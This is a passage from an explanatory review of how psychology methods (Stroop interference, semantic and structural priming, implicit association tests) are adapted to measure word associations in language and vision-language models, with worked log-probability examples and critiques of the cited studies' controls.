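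CLIP now named the ink colour in 77.8 percent of 500 images. In another 9.8 percent it named the ink colour, but the pseudoword resembled the name of that colour, as when BLIR was blue. So CLIP can identify the colour of letters, and something about real colour words causes most of the errors.

The effect could come from the meaning of the colour words or from their presence in the captions, because a pseudoword differs from a colour word in both respects. GRIV has no colour meaning, and it does not appear in any of the ten captions. When the image contains RED, one of the captions contains "red", and CLIP may give that caption a high score because the words match, whether or not it associates the word with a colour.

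Teker and colleagues tested this with a second control. They printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten colours and added "zarp" to the list of colours that CLIP could choose from. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. No association between "zarp" and a colour could have caused this, because there is no such colour. Matching the letters in the image to the letters in the caption must have been enough.

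The errors on pseudowords also suggest that spelling affects CLIP's answers. When the pseudoword resembled the name of a colour other than its ink, CLIP gave 62 wrong answers. In 28 of them it chose the colour that the pseudoword resembled, such as "green" for GRIV in red ink. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong colours, it would have chosen that colour about 7 times.

CLIP also learned to match letters in training, probably because captions on the web often repeat the text in a picture. So a learned association does seem to cause the errors, but it may link a word in an image to the same word in a caption, rather than a word to its colour. The "zarp" result shows that the link between image and caption is sufficient to cause errors, but both links could contribute when the word is RED.

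### Making the word harder to read

Teker and colleagues also varied how easy the words were to read. As they reduced the contrast between the letters and the background, CLIP's answers moved from the word to the ink:

| Contrast | Answers matching the word | Answers matching the ink |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Medium | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Low | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| None (letters invisible) | 0% | 100% |

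Font size had a similar effect at the largest sizes, where the word ran over the edge of the image. Over all 100 images, the share of answers that matched the ink colour rose from 13 percent at the smallest size to 33 percent at the largest.

These results make it unlikely that the captions caused the errors. The captions stayed the same at every contrast level, so if the errors came from a bias towards certain colour names or from the captions' wording, they should not have varied with contrast. The gradual change in errors with contrast also fits the idea that the word interferes only if CLIP reads it.

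But changing the contrast also changes how much colour the image contains. In the condition with invisible letters, the background must have been the same colour as the ink, because CLIP could not have named the ink colour from a plain white image. The colour then filled the whole picture, which made it much easier to name than the colour of a few letters. Prominent colour can outweigh text in other images too. For a picture of a green sign with the word STOP, CLIP scored a description of the colour at 0.83 and a description of the word at 0.17. Turning the letters upside down might be a better control, because it makes a word harder to read without changing the amount of colour.

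SigLIP-2 did not show the same pattern. It identified every word at every font size and named the ink colour in only 15 or 16 percent of images. At low contrast it favoured the ink colour in 66.7 percent of cases, but with invisible letters it did so in only 11.1 percent, and most of the rest were ties. All the percentages in this part of the results are multiples of one ninth, so they may come from as few as nine images per level. The legibility evidence therefore applies mainly to CLIP.

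Even a perfect legibility control could not separate the two kinds of learned link, because a model has to read RED both to match it to the word "red" in a caption and to associate it with the colour red.

### Was the question clear?

Most vision-language models write their answers, so the wording of the question also matters. Teker and colleagues asked six of them, "What color is the word in this image?" They chose this question because it is ambiguous. Someone who sees RED in blue ink could reasonably answer "blue" or "red".

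On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never named only the ink colour, while InstructBLIP did so in 28.9 percent of cases and LLaVA in 54.4 percent. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours in 31.1 percent of cases, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". That answer is correct and complete, so it would be wrong to count it as an intrusion.

Teker and colleagues compare the ambiguity of their question to the ambiguity people experience in a Stroop task, but this comparison seems mistaken. Stroop's students knew what to do but found it hard. When a model answers "red" to an ambiguous question, it may have followed a different reading of it without any difficulty.

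Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the sixth model, also received several clearer questions. Its share of answers that named the ink ranged from 24 to 97 percent. Some of the questions, without the instructions about the format of the answer, were:

| Question | Answers naming the ink |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
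| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The images were the same each time, so poor colour vision can't explain the low scores. The 97 percent score also shows that Qwen2-VL can name the ink colour when a conflicting word is present. Testing it with a single question could have made it look either almost unaffected by the conflict or almost unable to overcome it. The layout of the question had a similar effect in Fouilhé and colleagues' test of memorised capitals.

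The model usually failed to follow the instruction "State the ink color of the letters", which has only one reasonable interpretation, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. Teker and colleagues also found that all of Qwen2-VL's answers in a format check were single colour words, as requested, so an unhelpful answer format is not the reason either.

Telling the model to ignore the word did not help. It answered 31.1 percent of the incongruent images correctly when given a long instruction that included "Ignore the written word and answer ONLY the ink color", compared with 60.0 percent when given a short question about the ink colour. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew attention to it, but the results for the other questions give this idea little support. The model scored 45 percent when told to name the ink and "not the written word", which is higher than its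 scores on two questions that did not mention a word.

To rule out ambiguity, a researcher could add a worked example to the prompt, such as a picture of GREEN in pink ink with the answer "pink". This shows what the question means without relying on its wording. The example should use colours that do not appear in the test item, so that the model cannot copy the answer from it. Intrusions that remain after several such examples are unlikely to be caused by misunderstanding the question.

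### Longer lists of words

A model that can name the ink colour of one word may fail on a long list. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported this for leading models of the time in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, and *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in 2026. According to *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of 1 to 40 words and asked the models either to read the words or to name the colours. The lists contained congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of both, neutral words about offices, or strings of the letter X.

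On incongruent lists, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the ink colours correctly with 5 words, 57 percent with 10, 22 percent with 20 and 15 percent with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76 percent correctly with 20 words and 24 percent with 40. The figures for 20 words come from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, and the rest come from the journal's news release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan gives lower figures for 40 words, 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude. These probably refer to the mixed lists, where, according to EurekAlert!, accuracy on the incongruent words fell almost to zero.

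Long lists are difficult even without conflict, because the words may be small or the model may lose its place. The strings of X are a good control for this, because the model has to name just as many colours in the right order. Patel told Dolan that accuracy on these strings was nearly perfect. The models could also read long lists. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes word reading as near-perfect. So list length and letter size can't explain the errors.

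The neutral words show that readable text is not enough to cause the problem either. According to TechRadar, both models named colours less accurately for incongruent words than for neutral ones. But this control has the same weakness as CLIP's pseudowords. A model with a general tendency to repeat the text in an image would make errors on RED but might avoid them on DESK, because an office word such as "desk" is not a possible answer to a question about colour.

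It is also unclear why the interference grows with the length of the list. Patel and colleagues attribute it to a lack of executive control, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress a competing response. A simpler possibility is that early errors lead to later ones, because each answer becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. After the model has mistakenly read a few words instead of naming their colours, reading the next word fits the pattern so far. In mixed lists, the congruent words might make this worse, because reading the word and naming its colour give the same answer.

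A researcher could test this by showing the 40 words in 40 separate images. If accuracy stayed high, the difficulty would come from the list rather than the individual words. Another test would be to supply the first 20 answers, using the correct colours in one version of the prompt and the written words in the other, and let the model continue. If earlier errors cause later ones, the model should do much better after the correct answers. In that case, a score of 15 percent on a long list would greatly exaggerate how strongly any one word is associated with the model's answer.

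Misunderstanding the task is a less likely explanation. EurekAlert! describes a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten incongruent words without any instructions. It identified the picture as a Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got three of the ten colours wrong.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. These models are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones. Patel told Dolan that models could probably learn to handle longer lists with more training data.

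GPT-5 could already do the task perfectly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running a program. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person could blur their vision to avoid reading the words. The program measures the colour of the pixels without processing the word's meaning, so a correct answer gives no information about the association, although the method works well for someone who only wants the right colours. Researchers should switch off such tools or at least record when a model uses them.

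### Separating the explanations

There are three main explanations for why a model answers "red" when it sees RED in blue ink. The word may bring its colour to mind, the model may tend to give whatever text it sees, or it may have misunderstood the question. All three predict the same error, so counting more errors of this kind will not separate them. The following items would, because the explanations predict different answers:

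| Item, in blue ink | The word brings its colour to mind | The model tends to repeat text | The question is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED, ambiguous question | red | red | red or blue |
| RED, clear question with worked examples | red | red | blue |
| ZARP, with "zarp" as a possible answer | blue | zarp | zarp or blue |
| LEMON, with only colours as possible answers | yellow | blue | blue |

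The "zarp" result puts CLIP in the second column for at least part of the effect, because the captions stated clearly that they were about the colour of the text. The wording of the question makes a very large difference for Qwen2-VL, but the model still makes errors on clear questions. The controls used with GPT-4o and Claude fit either of the first two explanations.

LEMON is the most useful item for detecting a link between a word and its colour because "yellow" does not appear in the image, so a model cannot give that answer by repeating the text. If such words interfered less than the names of the ink colours but more than unrelated words, as they did for people in Klein's experiment, the model would probably be affected by both the word's meaning and whether it matches a possible answer. Colour words from another language would be a stronger test. ROJO, the Spanish word for red, is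 closely linked to the colour but shares only its first letter with "red".

Outright errors on LEMON may be rare, so the researcher can use the log-probability margin where the model's probabilities are available. This is the log-probability of "blue" minus that of "yellow", measured for LEMON in blue ink and for a neutral word such as TABLE in the same ink. If the margin is lower for LEMON, the word has made "yellow" relatively more probable. The researcher could measure how strongly each word is already linked to a colour by showing it in grey letters and asking which colour it suggests. Words with stronger links should cause more interference when the ink conflicts.

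## Testing whether an earlier word or sentence changes the answer

In the redefinition and Stroop tests, the word with the unwanted association is part of the task itself. A priming test instead puts it in the text before the question. The researcher changes only a word or sentence of that text and keeps the question the same, so any difference in the answer must come from the change.

### Turning priming into a prompt experiment

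Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, adapted word pairs that psychologists had used with people. They took a sentence with a gap, such as "I want to become a ___", and placed either a related word ("airplane") or an unrelated one ("table") before it. They then compared the probability of the target, "pilot", in the two cases. *Facilitation* is the difference:

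facilitation = log P(target, given the related prime) − log P(target, given the unrelated prime)

As with the fixed answers in Wang's test, the target's overall frequency and length should mostly cancel out. A negative value means the related word made the target less probable than the unrelated word did.

The primes themselves may still differ in frequency or in how odd they look before the sentence. One solution is to choose two primes that are each related to a different target. Here is a hypothetical example for "I want to become a ___", with invented log-probabilities in nats:

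| Prime | "pilot" | "nurse" | Margin of "pilot" over "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.0 | −5.2 | +0.2 |
| "Airplane." | −4.0 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| "Hospital." | −5.5 | −4.8 | −0.7 |

Facilitation for "pilot" is −4.0 − (−5.5) = 1.5 nats, so "pilot" is about 4.5 times as probable after "airplane" as after "hospital". For "nurse" it is −4.8 − (−6.5) = 1.7 nats. The two add up to 3.2 nats, the same amount by which the margin falls, from +2.5 to −0.7.

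Now suppose "airplane" is an awkward opening that lowers the log probability of every job by an extra 1 nat. Facilitation would fall to 0.5 for "pilot" and rise to 2.7 for "nurse", but the total would still be 3.2. Swapping the roles of the primes therefore removes any effect that a prime has on both targets equally.

Compared with the row without a prime, "hospital" raises the log probability of "nurse" by only 0.4 nats. The other 1.3 nats of facilitation come from "airplane" lowering it. The row without a prime is a looser control, though, because its prompt has no opening word.

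### When a related word stops helping

Misra and colleagues tested BERT on 2,112 sets of words, each containing a target, a related prime and an unrelated prime. For every set, the target appeared in ten natural sentences and in a neutral one, "the last word of this sentence is ___". The natural sentences differed in how strongly they pointed to a particular word. Misra and colleagues call this *constraint* and measure it as the probability of the most likely word when there is no prime.

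Facilitation was largest in the neutral sentence and shrank as constraint increased. Part of this decrease is a ceiling effect, since the log probability of a word that already has a probability of 0.8 can rise by at most 0.22 nats. But a ceiling cannot explain why related words sometimes made the target much less probable.

BERT-large, the bigger of the two versions tested, gave "bacon" a probability of 78 percent in "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" when the prime was "meteorite". When the prime was "pork", "bacon" fell out of the top five answers, which means its probability was no more than about 3 percent. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day ___, changing the prime from "champagne" to "drawing" cut the probability of "painting" from 79 to 10 percent and raised that of "drawing" from 6 to 88 percent. The log-probability margin of "painting" over "drawing"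 fell from about +2.6 to −2.2 nats.

These look like two different kinds of interference. "Drawing" fits the gap, so BERT could have copied it from the prompt. Copying does not explain the fall in "bacon", because "pork" was not among the top five answers, which were eggs, potatoes, tea, pancakes and cheese. Perhaps BERT treated "pork" as an item already on the menu, which made a second pork product a less likely answer, but the experiment did not test this.

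It is harder to say how common interference was. Misra and colleagues also used a strict criterion, which counted a target as primed only if it was more probable after the related word than in either of the other conditions, an unrelated word or no prime. For the smaller BERT with single-word primes, the share of primed targets fell below half once constraint reached about 0.7, which they take as the point where distraction becomes more common than facilitation. But if the three probabilities differed only by chance, the target would be most probable after the related word just a third of the time, so a share slightly below half is compatible with some remaining facilitation.

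### Misleading primes and copying

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took facts that BERT-large completed correctly and put a misleading prime in front of each, a wrong answer followed by a question mark. For "Birds can ___", the log-probabilities were −0.5 for "fly" and −2.8 for "talk". Adding "Talk?" changed them to −2.5 and −0.2, so the margin of "fly" over "talk" went from +2.3 to −2.3 and BERT answered "talk". Adding "Pigeon?" before "A beagle is a type of ___" cut the margin of "dog" over "pigeon" from 4.0 to 0.1, but BERT still answered "dog".

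Some wrong answers were more misleading than others. The table gives results for the largest set, which had 7,034 facts, with examples for "Munich is located in ___":

| Words placed before the sentence | Example | Facts that BERT then got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1% |
| Correct answer to a similar question | "Somalia?" | 48.3% |
| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9% |
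| Highly ranked wrong answer, then 20 short neutral sentences | "Prussia?" … "Good to know." | 41.2% |

The wrong answers that BERT already favoured did the most damage. This could be an effect of prior strength, but copying could produce the same pattern. If mentioning any word raised its log-probability by 3 nats, "Prussia" might overtake the correct answer because it starts close behind, while "dinosaurs" would still be too far behind. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether "Prussia" gains more nats from being mentioned than "dinosaurs" does.

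A simpler method is to use primes that are not possible answers, like LEMON in the colour test. "Parrot?" could replace "Talk?" before "Birds can ___", with "Eagle?" as the comparison. If "talk" became more likely relative to "fly" after "Parrot?" than after "Eagle?", copying could not be the reason.

Reversing a pair of words can also help to identify the kind of association. "Stomach" often comes just before "ache", but "ache" rarely comes just before "stomach". If "stomach" raised the probability of "ache" much more than the reverse, the model might have learned a common phrase rather than a link between meanings. The two words should have similar frequencies, or the researcher should compare each word's probability after the related prime with its probability after an unrelated one. Misra and colleagues' data included such phrases, but BERT showed the most facilitation for synonyms, antonyms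 and members of the same category.

### Related words in later models

BERT is an old model that can use the words on both sides of a gap, but more recent work suggests that related words can also mislead later models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to unusual but possible events with those they give to impossible ones. To illustrate, ending "The surgeon was handed a towel by the ___" with "florist" makes the event unusual but possible, while "scalpel" makes it impossible but is more closely related to "surgeon". Models were worse at favouring the possible event when its key word was unrelated to the context, when the impossible event's key word was related, and especially when both were true. Larger models did about as well as smaller ones on these pairs, and if anything got worse as training went on.

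This is closer to interference than to facilitation, because the related word is the wrong choice. But the test compares two different endings, which may also differ in frequency. Adding a prime before the same two endings would control for frequency.

Even in a current model, facilitation is not an estimate of how much a prime would speed up a person. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that models explain people's reading behaviour less well as they become better at predicting the next word.

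### Priming a sentence structure

Sentence structure can also act as a prime. English has two ways to describe giving, a *prepositional* form ("gave the ball to the boy") and a *double-object* form ("gave the boy the ball"). People who have just heard or read one form are more likely to use it again, even with different words. Psychologists call this *structural priming*. It makes copying easier to rule out, because the prime and the target can share a structure without sharing any words.

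Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, built a large test of this kind. One target was "The professor sent the tea to the band". Its matching prime was "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the other prime was "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". They calculated:

priming effect = log P(target, given a prime with the same structure) − log P(target, given a prime with the other structure)

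In the main set of giving sentences, primes and targets shared no words, not even "a" or "to". Sinclair and colleagues also excluded nouns and verbs that people associate with each other, and used only common nouns and verbs. They tested active and passive sentences too, where they could not avoid some repetition of "by".

In GPT2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the matching prime made the target more probable for 72.1 percent of double-object targets, 65.4 percent of prepositional targets, 81.0 percent of passive targets and 60.5 percent of active targets. If structure had no effect, the double-object and prepositional figures should average about 50 percent, and so should the passive and active figures.

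Researchers need to test targets with both structures because one type of prime may make every target more likely. In the smallest version of DialoGPT, a model based on GPT-2 and trained further on dialogue, passive primes raised the probability of active targets more than active primes did. A researcher who tested only passive targets would have found a large priming effect and might have attributed it to the matching structure.

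*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found similar imbalances in GPT2-large and in versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 billion weights. Only 26 to 38 percent of items showed a positive effect for both structures. Part of the imbalance came from how the effect was scored. Both versions of a target begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the". If a double-object prime makes those words more probable, the score for the double-object version rises and the score for the prepositional version falls by the same amount, even though the two versions don't yet differ. Jumelet and colleagues therefore recalculated the effect from the first word that differs. In the chat version of Llama 2, this weakened the negative correlation between the two structures' scores from −0.76 to −0.52.

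### Shared words and similar meanings

Sinclair and colleagues then reintroduced some repetition between the prime and the target. In GPT2-large, priming was stronger when the two sentences had nouns or verbs with similar meanings, though the increase was smaller for prepositional sentences. Repeating the verb strengthened priming more than repeating all the nouns. For active and double-object targets, repeating only small words such as "the" strengthened it more than any other partial repetition. Using the target sentence itself as the prime had a larger effect than any partial repetition, ranging from 2.5 nats for active sentences to 10.1 for double-object ones.

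Jumelet and colleagues calculated the effect of repetition separately for each token. Repeating nouns raised the probability of those nouns but had no effect on the rest of the sentence, as one would expect from copying. Repeating the verb also affected the nouns after it. If the prime contained "gave the boy the ball", the model assigned a higher probability to a noun for a person after "gave the" in the target. A repeated preposition cannot explain this, because that noun comes before any preposition. But the model could still have been following a pattern from the prompt, "gave the" plus a person, rather than an association it had learned in training between the verb and a structure.

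In a regression, Jumelet and colleagues found that shared verbs, prepositions and determiners (words like "a" and "the") were among the strongest predictors of priming, while similarity in meaning had a fairly weak effect. A test whose two sentences share prepositions or determiners may therefore measure repetition as much as structure.

Even when the prime and target share no words, priming can still depend on whether the prime makes sense. When Sinclair and colleagues gave GPT2-large nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect became negative for active and prepositional targets. It stayed positive for passive and double-object targets but was smaller than with sensible primes.

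Those experiments scored fixed targets, but Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, let models write their own endings. They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen3, EuroLLM and Phi-2 families, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights and no instruction tuning. Each model read a prime and then continued a sentence such as "The student sent the", which can end with either "teacher a letter" or "letter to the teacher". Each of these two structures was more common after a prime with the same structure than after no prime, a prime with neither structure, or a prime with the other structure.

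The prepositional form was more common to begin with and gained more percentage points, but the double-object form had the larger proportional increase, so the two measures disagreed about which structure was easier to prime. For example, a hypothetical rise from 20 to 30 percent is larger in points than a rise from 2 to 6 percent, but the second is a threefold increase. It is therefore best to report the starting and final rates, not just one measure of change.

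Priming was generally stronger when the target began with a noun from the prime, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". Reusing the noun makes the text more coherent but also repeats a word, and Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of coherence and repetition. They also found that endings with the primed structure repeated more of the prime's words. Some of this overlap is expected because two prepositional sentences are likely to share "to" whatever they are about.

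The exact rates are uncertain because another model classified most of the endings. When Pucci and colleagues compared its labels with their own, it was 86 to 90 percent accurate overall but correctly identified only 58 to 65 percent of the double-object sentences.

### Why unexpected structures have a stronger effect

People tend to show more structural priming when the prime is unexpected, which psychologists call the *inverse frequency effect*. "Give" usually takes the double-object form in English ("gave the boy the ball"), so "gave the ball to the boy" should be the stronger prime.

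Jumelet and colleagues found that primes had larger effects on language models when the model assigned them a lower probability, and when their verb usually favoured the other structure. Together, the factors in their regressions explained about a quarter of the variation in priming.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested the effect with 22 verbs, using primes and targets that shared no words. They measured each model's bias toward the prepositional form for each verb, from 0 to 1. They then used the verb in a prime and measured the prepositional form's share of the probability in a target with a different verb.

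In GPT-3, when the recipient was a pronoun ("gave her a book"), a one-point increase in the prime verb's preference for the prepositional form lowered that form's share in the target by 7.8 percentage points. This happened after both kinds of prime, as the inverse frequency effect predicts. With such a verb, a double-object prime is more surprising, so it pushes the target further towards the double-object form, while a prepositional prime is less surprising, so it does less to favour the prepositional form. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 showed the same pattern, but GPT-2 models showed no reliable effect. Without pronouns, the 95 percent intervals for GPT-3 included zero.

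Copying the prime's structure would not produce this pattern, since the structure is the same whichever verb the prime contains. A simple association between the verb and its usual structure would produce the opposite pattern, because a verb that favours the prepositional form would raise the prepositional share. A larger priming effect therefore does not always mean a stronger association.

The cause of the effect is less clear. Zhou, Frank and McCoy argue that the model computes something like a prediction error while it processes the prime, and adjusts its predictions more when the error is larger. They found the same effect when they updated the weights of a small GPT-2 model on one prime, and the size of such updates depends on prediction error. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the effect also appears in the human writing that models train on, so models may have learned it from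 that writing.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) gives some reason to think that ordinary priming and the inverse frequency effect work differently. The researchers recorded activations from prompts with primes and added them to runs without a prime. From layer 15 of 40 onwards in Llama-2-13B, this moved targets towards the primed structure for all 22 verbs, but the inverse frequency effect disappeared. Verbs that favoured the prepositional form now pushed targets towards it, as a simple association would. The researchers recorded activations only at the verb, so the information behind the inverse frequency effect may have been at another position.

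### Combining a prime with a conflict

Facilitation is weaker evidence than interference because using a related word is often the right thing to do. Someone who reads "Airplane. I want to become a ___" might reasonably take the first word as a hint and answer "pilot". A model that gives the same answer has used an association, but it had no instruction to ignore the first word. Facilitation therefore can't show whether the association would still affect the answer if the model had to ignore it.

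"Airplane" might also make "pilot" more probable only because it makes all travel words more probable, including "passenger" and "luggage". Measuring those words as well would show how specific the association is.

A conflict test can avoid both the ambiguity of facilitation and the copying problem with misleading primes. For example, a prompt could begin with "Hospital." or "Envelope." and continue with "Ignore the first word. Sam wants to be a pilot. The job Sam wants is ___". The target is "pilot" and the distractor is "nurse". The model cannot copy "nurse" because it does not appear in the prompt, and "pilot" appears equally often in both versions. If the margin of "pilot" over "nurse" is lower after "hospital", the prime has interfered with an answer stated in the prompt. A second set of prompts should make "nurse" the correct answer and use "airplane" as the misleading prime, in case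 "hospital" affects the margin for some other reason.

This design also improves on Wang's redefinition test, in which the question differed between the two prompts. Here the researcher can keep the question fixed and vary only how closely the prime is related to the distractor, for example from "hospital" to "bandage" to "envelope". If interference falls in that order, and the primes are similar in frequency and length, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

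## Adapting the implicit association test

In people, the implicit association test scores the delay when two categories that they don't associate share a key. Language models have no useful reaction time, so researchers have tried three adaptations that score something else:

| Adaptation | What the model does | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Word assignment | Writes one of two names after each word in a list | How often the pairings fit a stereotype |
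| Forced-choice sorting | Chooses which of two category pairs a word belongs to | Extra errors when the pairs go against a stereotype |
| Reasoning length | Sorts a word by a stated rule, after writing out its reasoning | Extra reasoning when the rule goes against a stereotype |

### Assigning words to names

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave models two names and a shuffled list of words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. For example, the names might be Julia and Ben, with half the words about home and half about work. The score is:

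score = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

The score is +1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if the pairings show no preference, and −1 if every pairing contradicts it. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

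Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on average for 19 of them. GPT-4 was among the models with larger biases, although it had seemed almost unbiased on standard tests. On one of those tests, when a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

Word assignment can detect an association, but it does not measure interference, because no answer is correct and nothing in the prompt tells the model to ignore the stereotype. A model that has to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for "office" has little besides the stereotype to base its choice on. It may also give the stereotyped answer because the list looks like an exercise about stereotypes.

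There is some evidence that the apparent purpose of the task matters. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that includes words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. They gave 83 Dutch speakers the human test and seven models the word assignment task. The people strongly associated Straattaal words with the names of people from migrant backgrounds, as did most of the models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 0.80, but Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05.

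The models' scores rose by 0.36 on average when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds. They fell when the prompt told the model to answer as a Straattaal user, whereas human users and non-users had similar scores. Word assignment therefore seems to measure something that instructions change more easily than what the human test measures. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which uses a related task, interprets its scores as explicit associations between meanings, not as unconscious attitudes.

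### Sorting words with a correct answer

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) kept the conflict of the original test. Suppose the model must match the word "salary" to a pair of labels. It chooses between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" in the congruent block, and between "Male + Family" and "Female + Career" in the incongruent block. The correct answer is always the pair that contains "Career", so the gender labels are irrelevant. If the model associates careers with men, it may wrongly choose "Male + Family" in the incongruent block.

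A model may also refuse to answer or reply with something other than "A" or "B". Counting these replies as errors would mix up reluctance with interference, so Cohen and Kincaid analysed the data in two stages:

1. They estimated the probability of a valid answer, meaning a clear "A" or "B".
2. Using only the valid answers, they estimated the probability of a correct one.

Both stages took account of the model, the topic, the block and differences between individual words. The measure of interference comes from the second stage:

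ΔP = P(correct, if valid, in the congruent block) − P(correct, if valid, in the incongruent block)

For example, suppose a model gets all 80 congruent trials right, refuses 10 of the 80 incongruent ones and gets the other 70 right. If refusals counted as errors, ΔP would be 1 − 70/80 = 0.125. The two-stage analysis counts refusals in the first stage, so ΔP is 1 − 70/70 = 0.

This separation does not completely solve the problem, because a model that refuses mainly on words it would have sorted wrongly will still look too accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least 79 valid answers out of 80 in every condition, so refusals could have changed their accuracy very little. GPT-5 gave 75 in each, and a few missing answers can matter in a test of this size. In the unlikely case that all five missing incongruent answers would have been wrong and all five missing congruent answers right,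 including them would have raised its ΔP by about 0.06.

The estimates of ΔP, with 95 percent intervals, were:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

For Claude Sonnet 4, a ΔP of 0.086 over 80 trials means that the conflict between gender and career caused about seven extra errors, with an interval from 2 to 14. For gender and science, the ΔP of 0.020 amounts to one or two extra errors. These conversions are approximate because ΔP comes from a fitted statistical model rather than a count. For example, in the first stage, the fitted probability of a valid answer from GPT-5 was over 98 percent, but the observed share was 93.8 percent.

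Cohen and Kincaid also shuffled the labels "congruent" and "incongruent" among the trials and repeated the analysis. The estimate for Claude on gender and career fell from 0.086 to about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the original result.

### Ceiling effects and single runs

GPT-5 may still have the association even though its estimates are near zero, because strong interference can add very few errors when a model rarely makes them. Suppose a conflict lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 nats in two models. One normally gets 95 percent right and drops to 81 percent, which is about 11 extra errors in 80 trials. The other normally gets 99.9 percent right and drops only to about 99.6 percent, which is less than one extra error.

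This example suggests that ΔP is not robust when accuracy is near its ceiling, although Cohen and Kincaid consider it robust there. They acknowledge that a ΔP of zero does not prove neutrality. A log-probability margin would be more sensitive.

The experiment was also small. Each model was given each word once per block, at default settings that allow some randomness in its answers. A second run could easily have produced four or ten extra errors from Claude instead of seven. The intervals account for chance variation between trials but not for changes in prompt wording, which Cohen and Kincaid did not test.

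The researcher could also run a neutral version with pairs such as "Blue + Career" and "Green + Family", then swap the colours. If the model made as many extra errors after this swap as in the gendered version, gender stereotypes would not be needed to explain the result.

### Counting reasoning tokens

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens in these steps. The count varies between questions, and can do so even when every answer is correct.

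They told each model to follow a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", or the reverse. They then gave it a name such as "Steve" to sort. The models took ten tests of this kind, with 20 wordings of the question. The table shows how many more tokens they used on average under the incongruent rule in three of the tests:

| Model | Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | Men and women, career and family | European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant |
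|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +62 | +29 | +192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +63 | +32 | +9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +88 | +15 | +9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +202 | +6 | +22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +21 | −67 | −47 |

Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens under the incongruent rule than under the congruent rule. OpenAI reports this model's token counts only in multiples of 64, so the differences are approximate. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B also used more tokens under the incongruent rule in most tests.

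Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only three tests, those about flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people. In the other seven, including every test about race or gender, it used more tokens when the rule agreed with the stereotype.

Refusals, nearly all of which occurred in the three tests about race, complicate the comparison. Claude refused 21 percent of all questions, and 84 percent of its refusals came under the congruent rule. The model o3-mini refused 6 percent, with 85 percent of its refusals under the incongruent rule. Lee and Lai excluded refusals because they tended to be much longer than other answers. When they included refusals, o3-mini's effects on the race tests grew from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 0.8.

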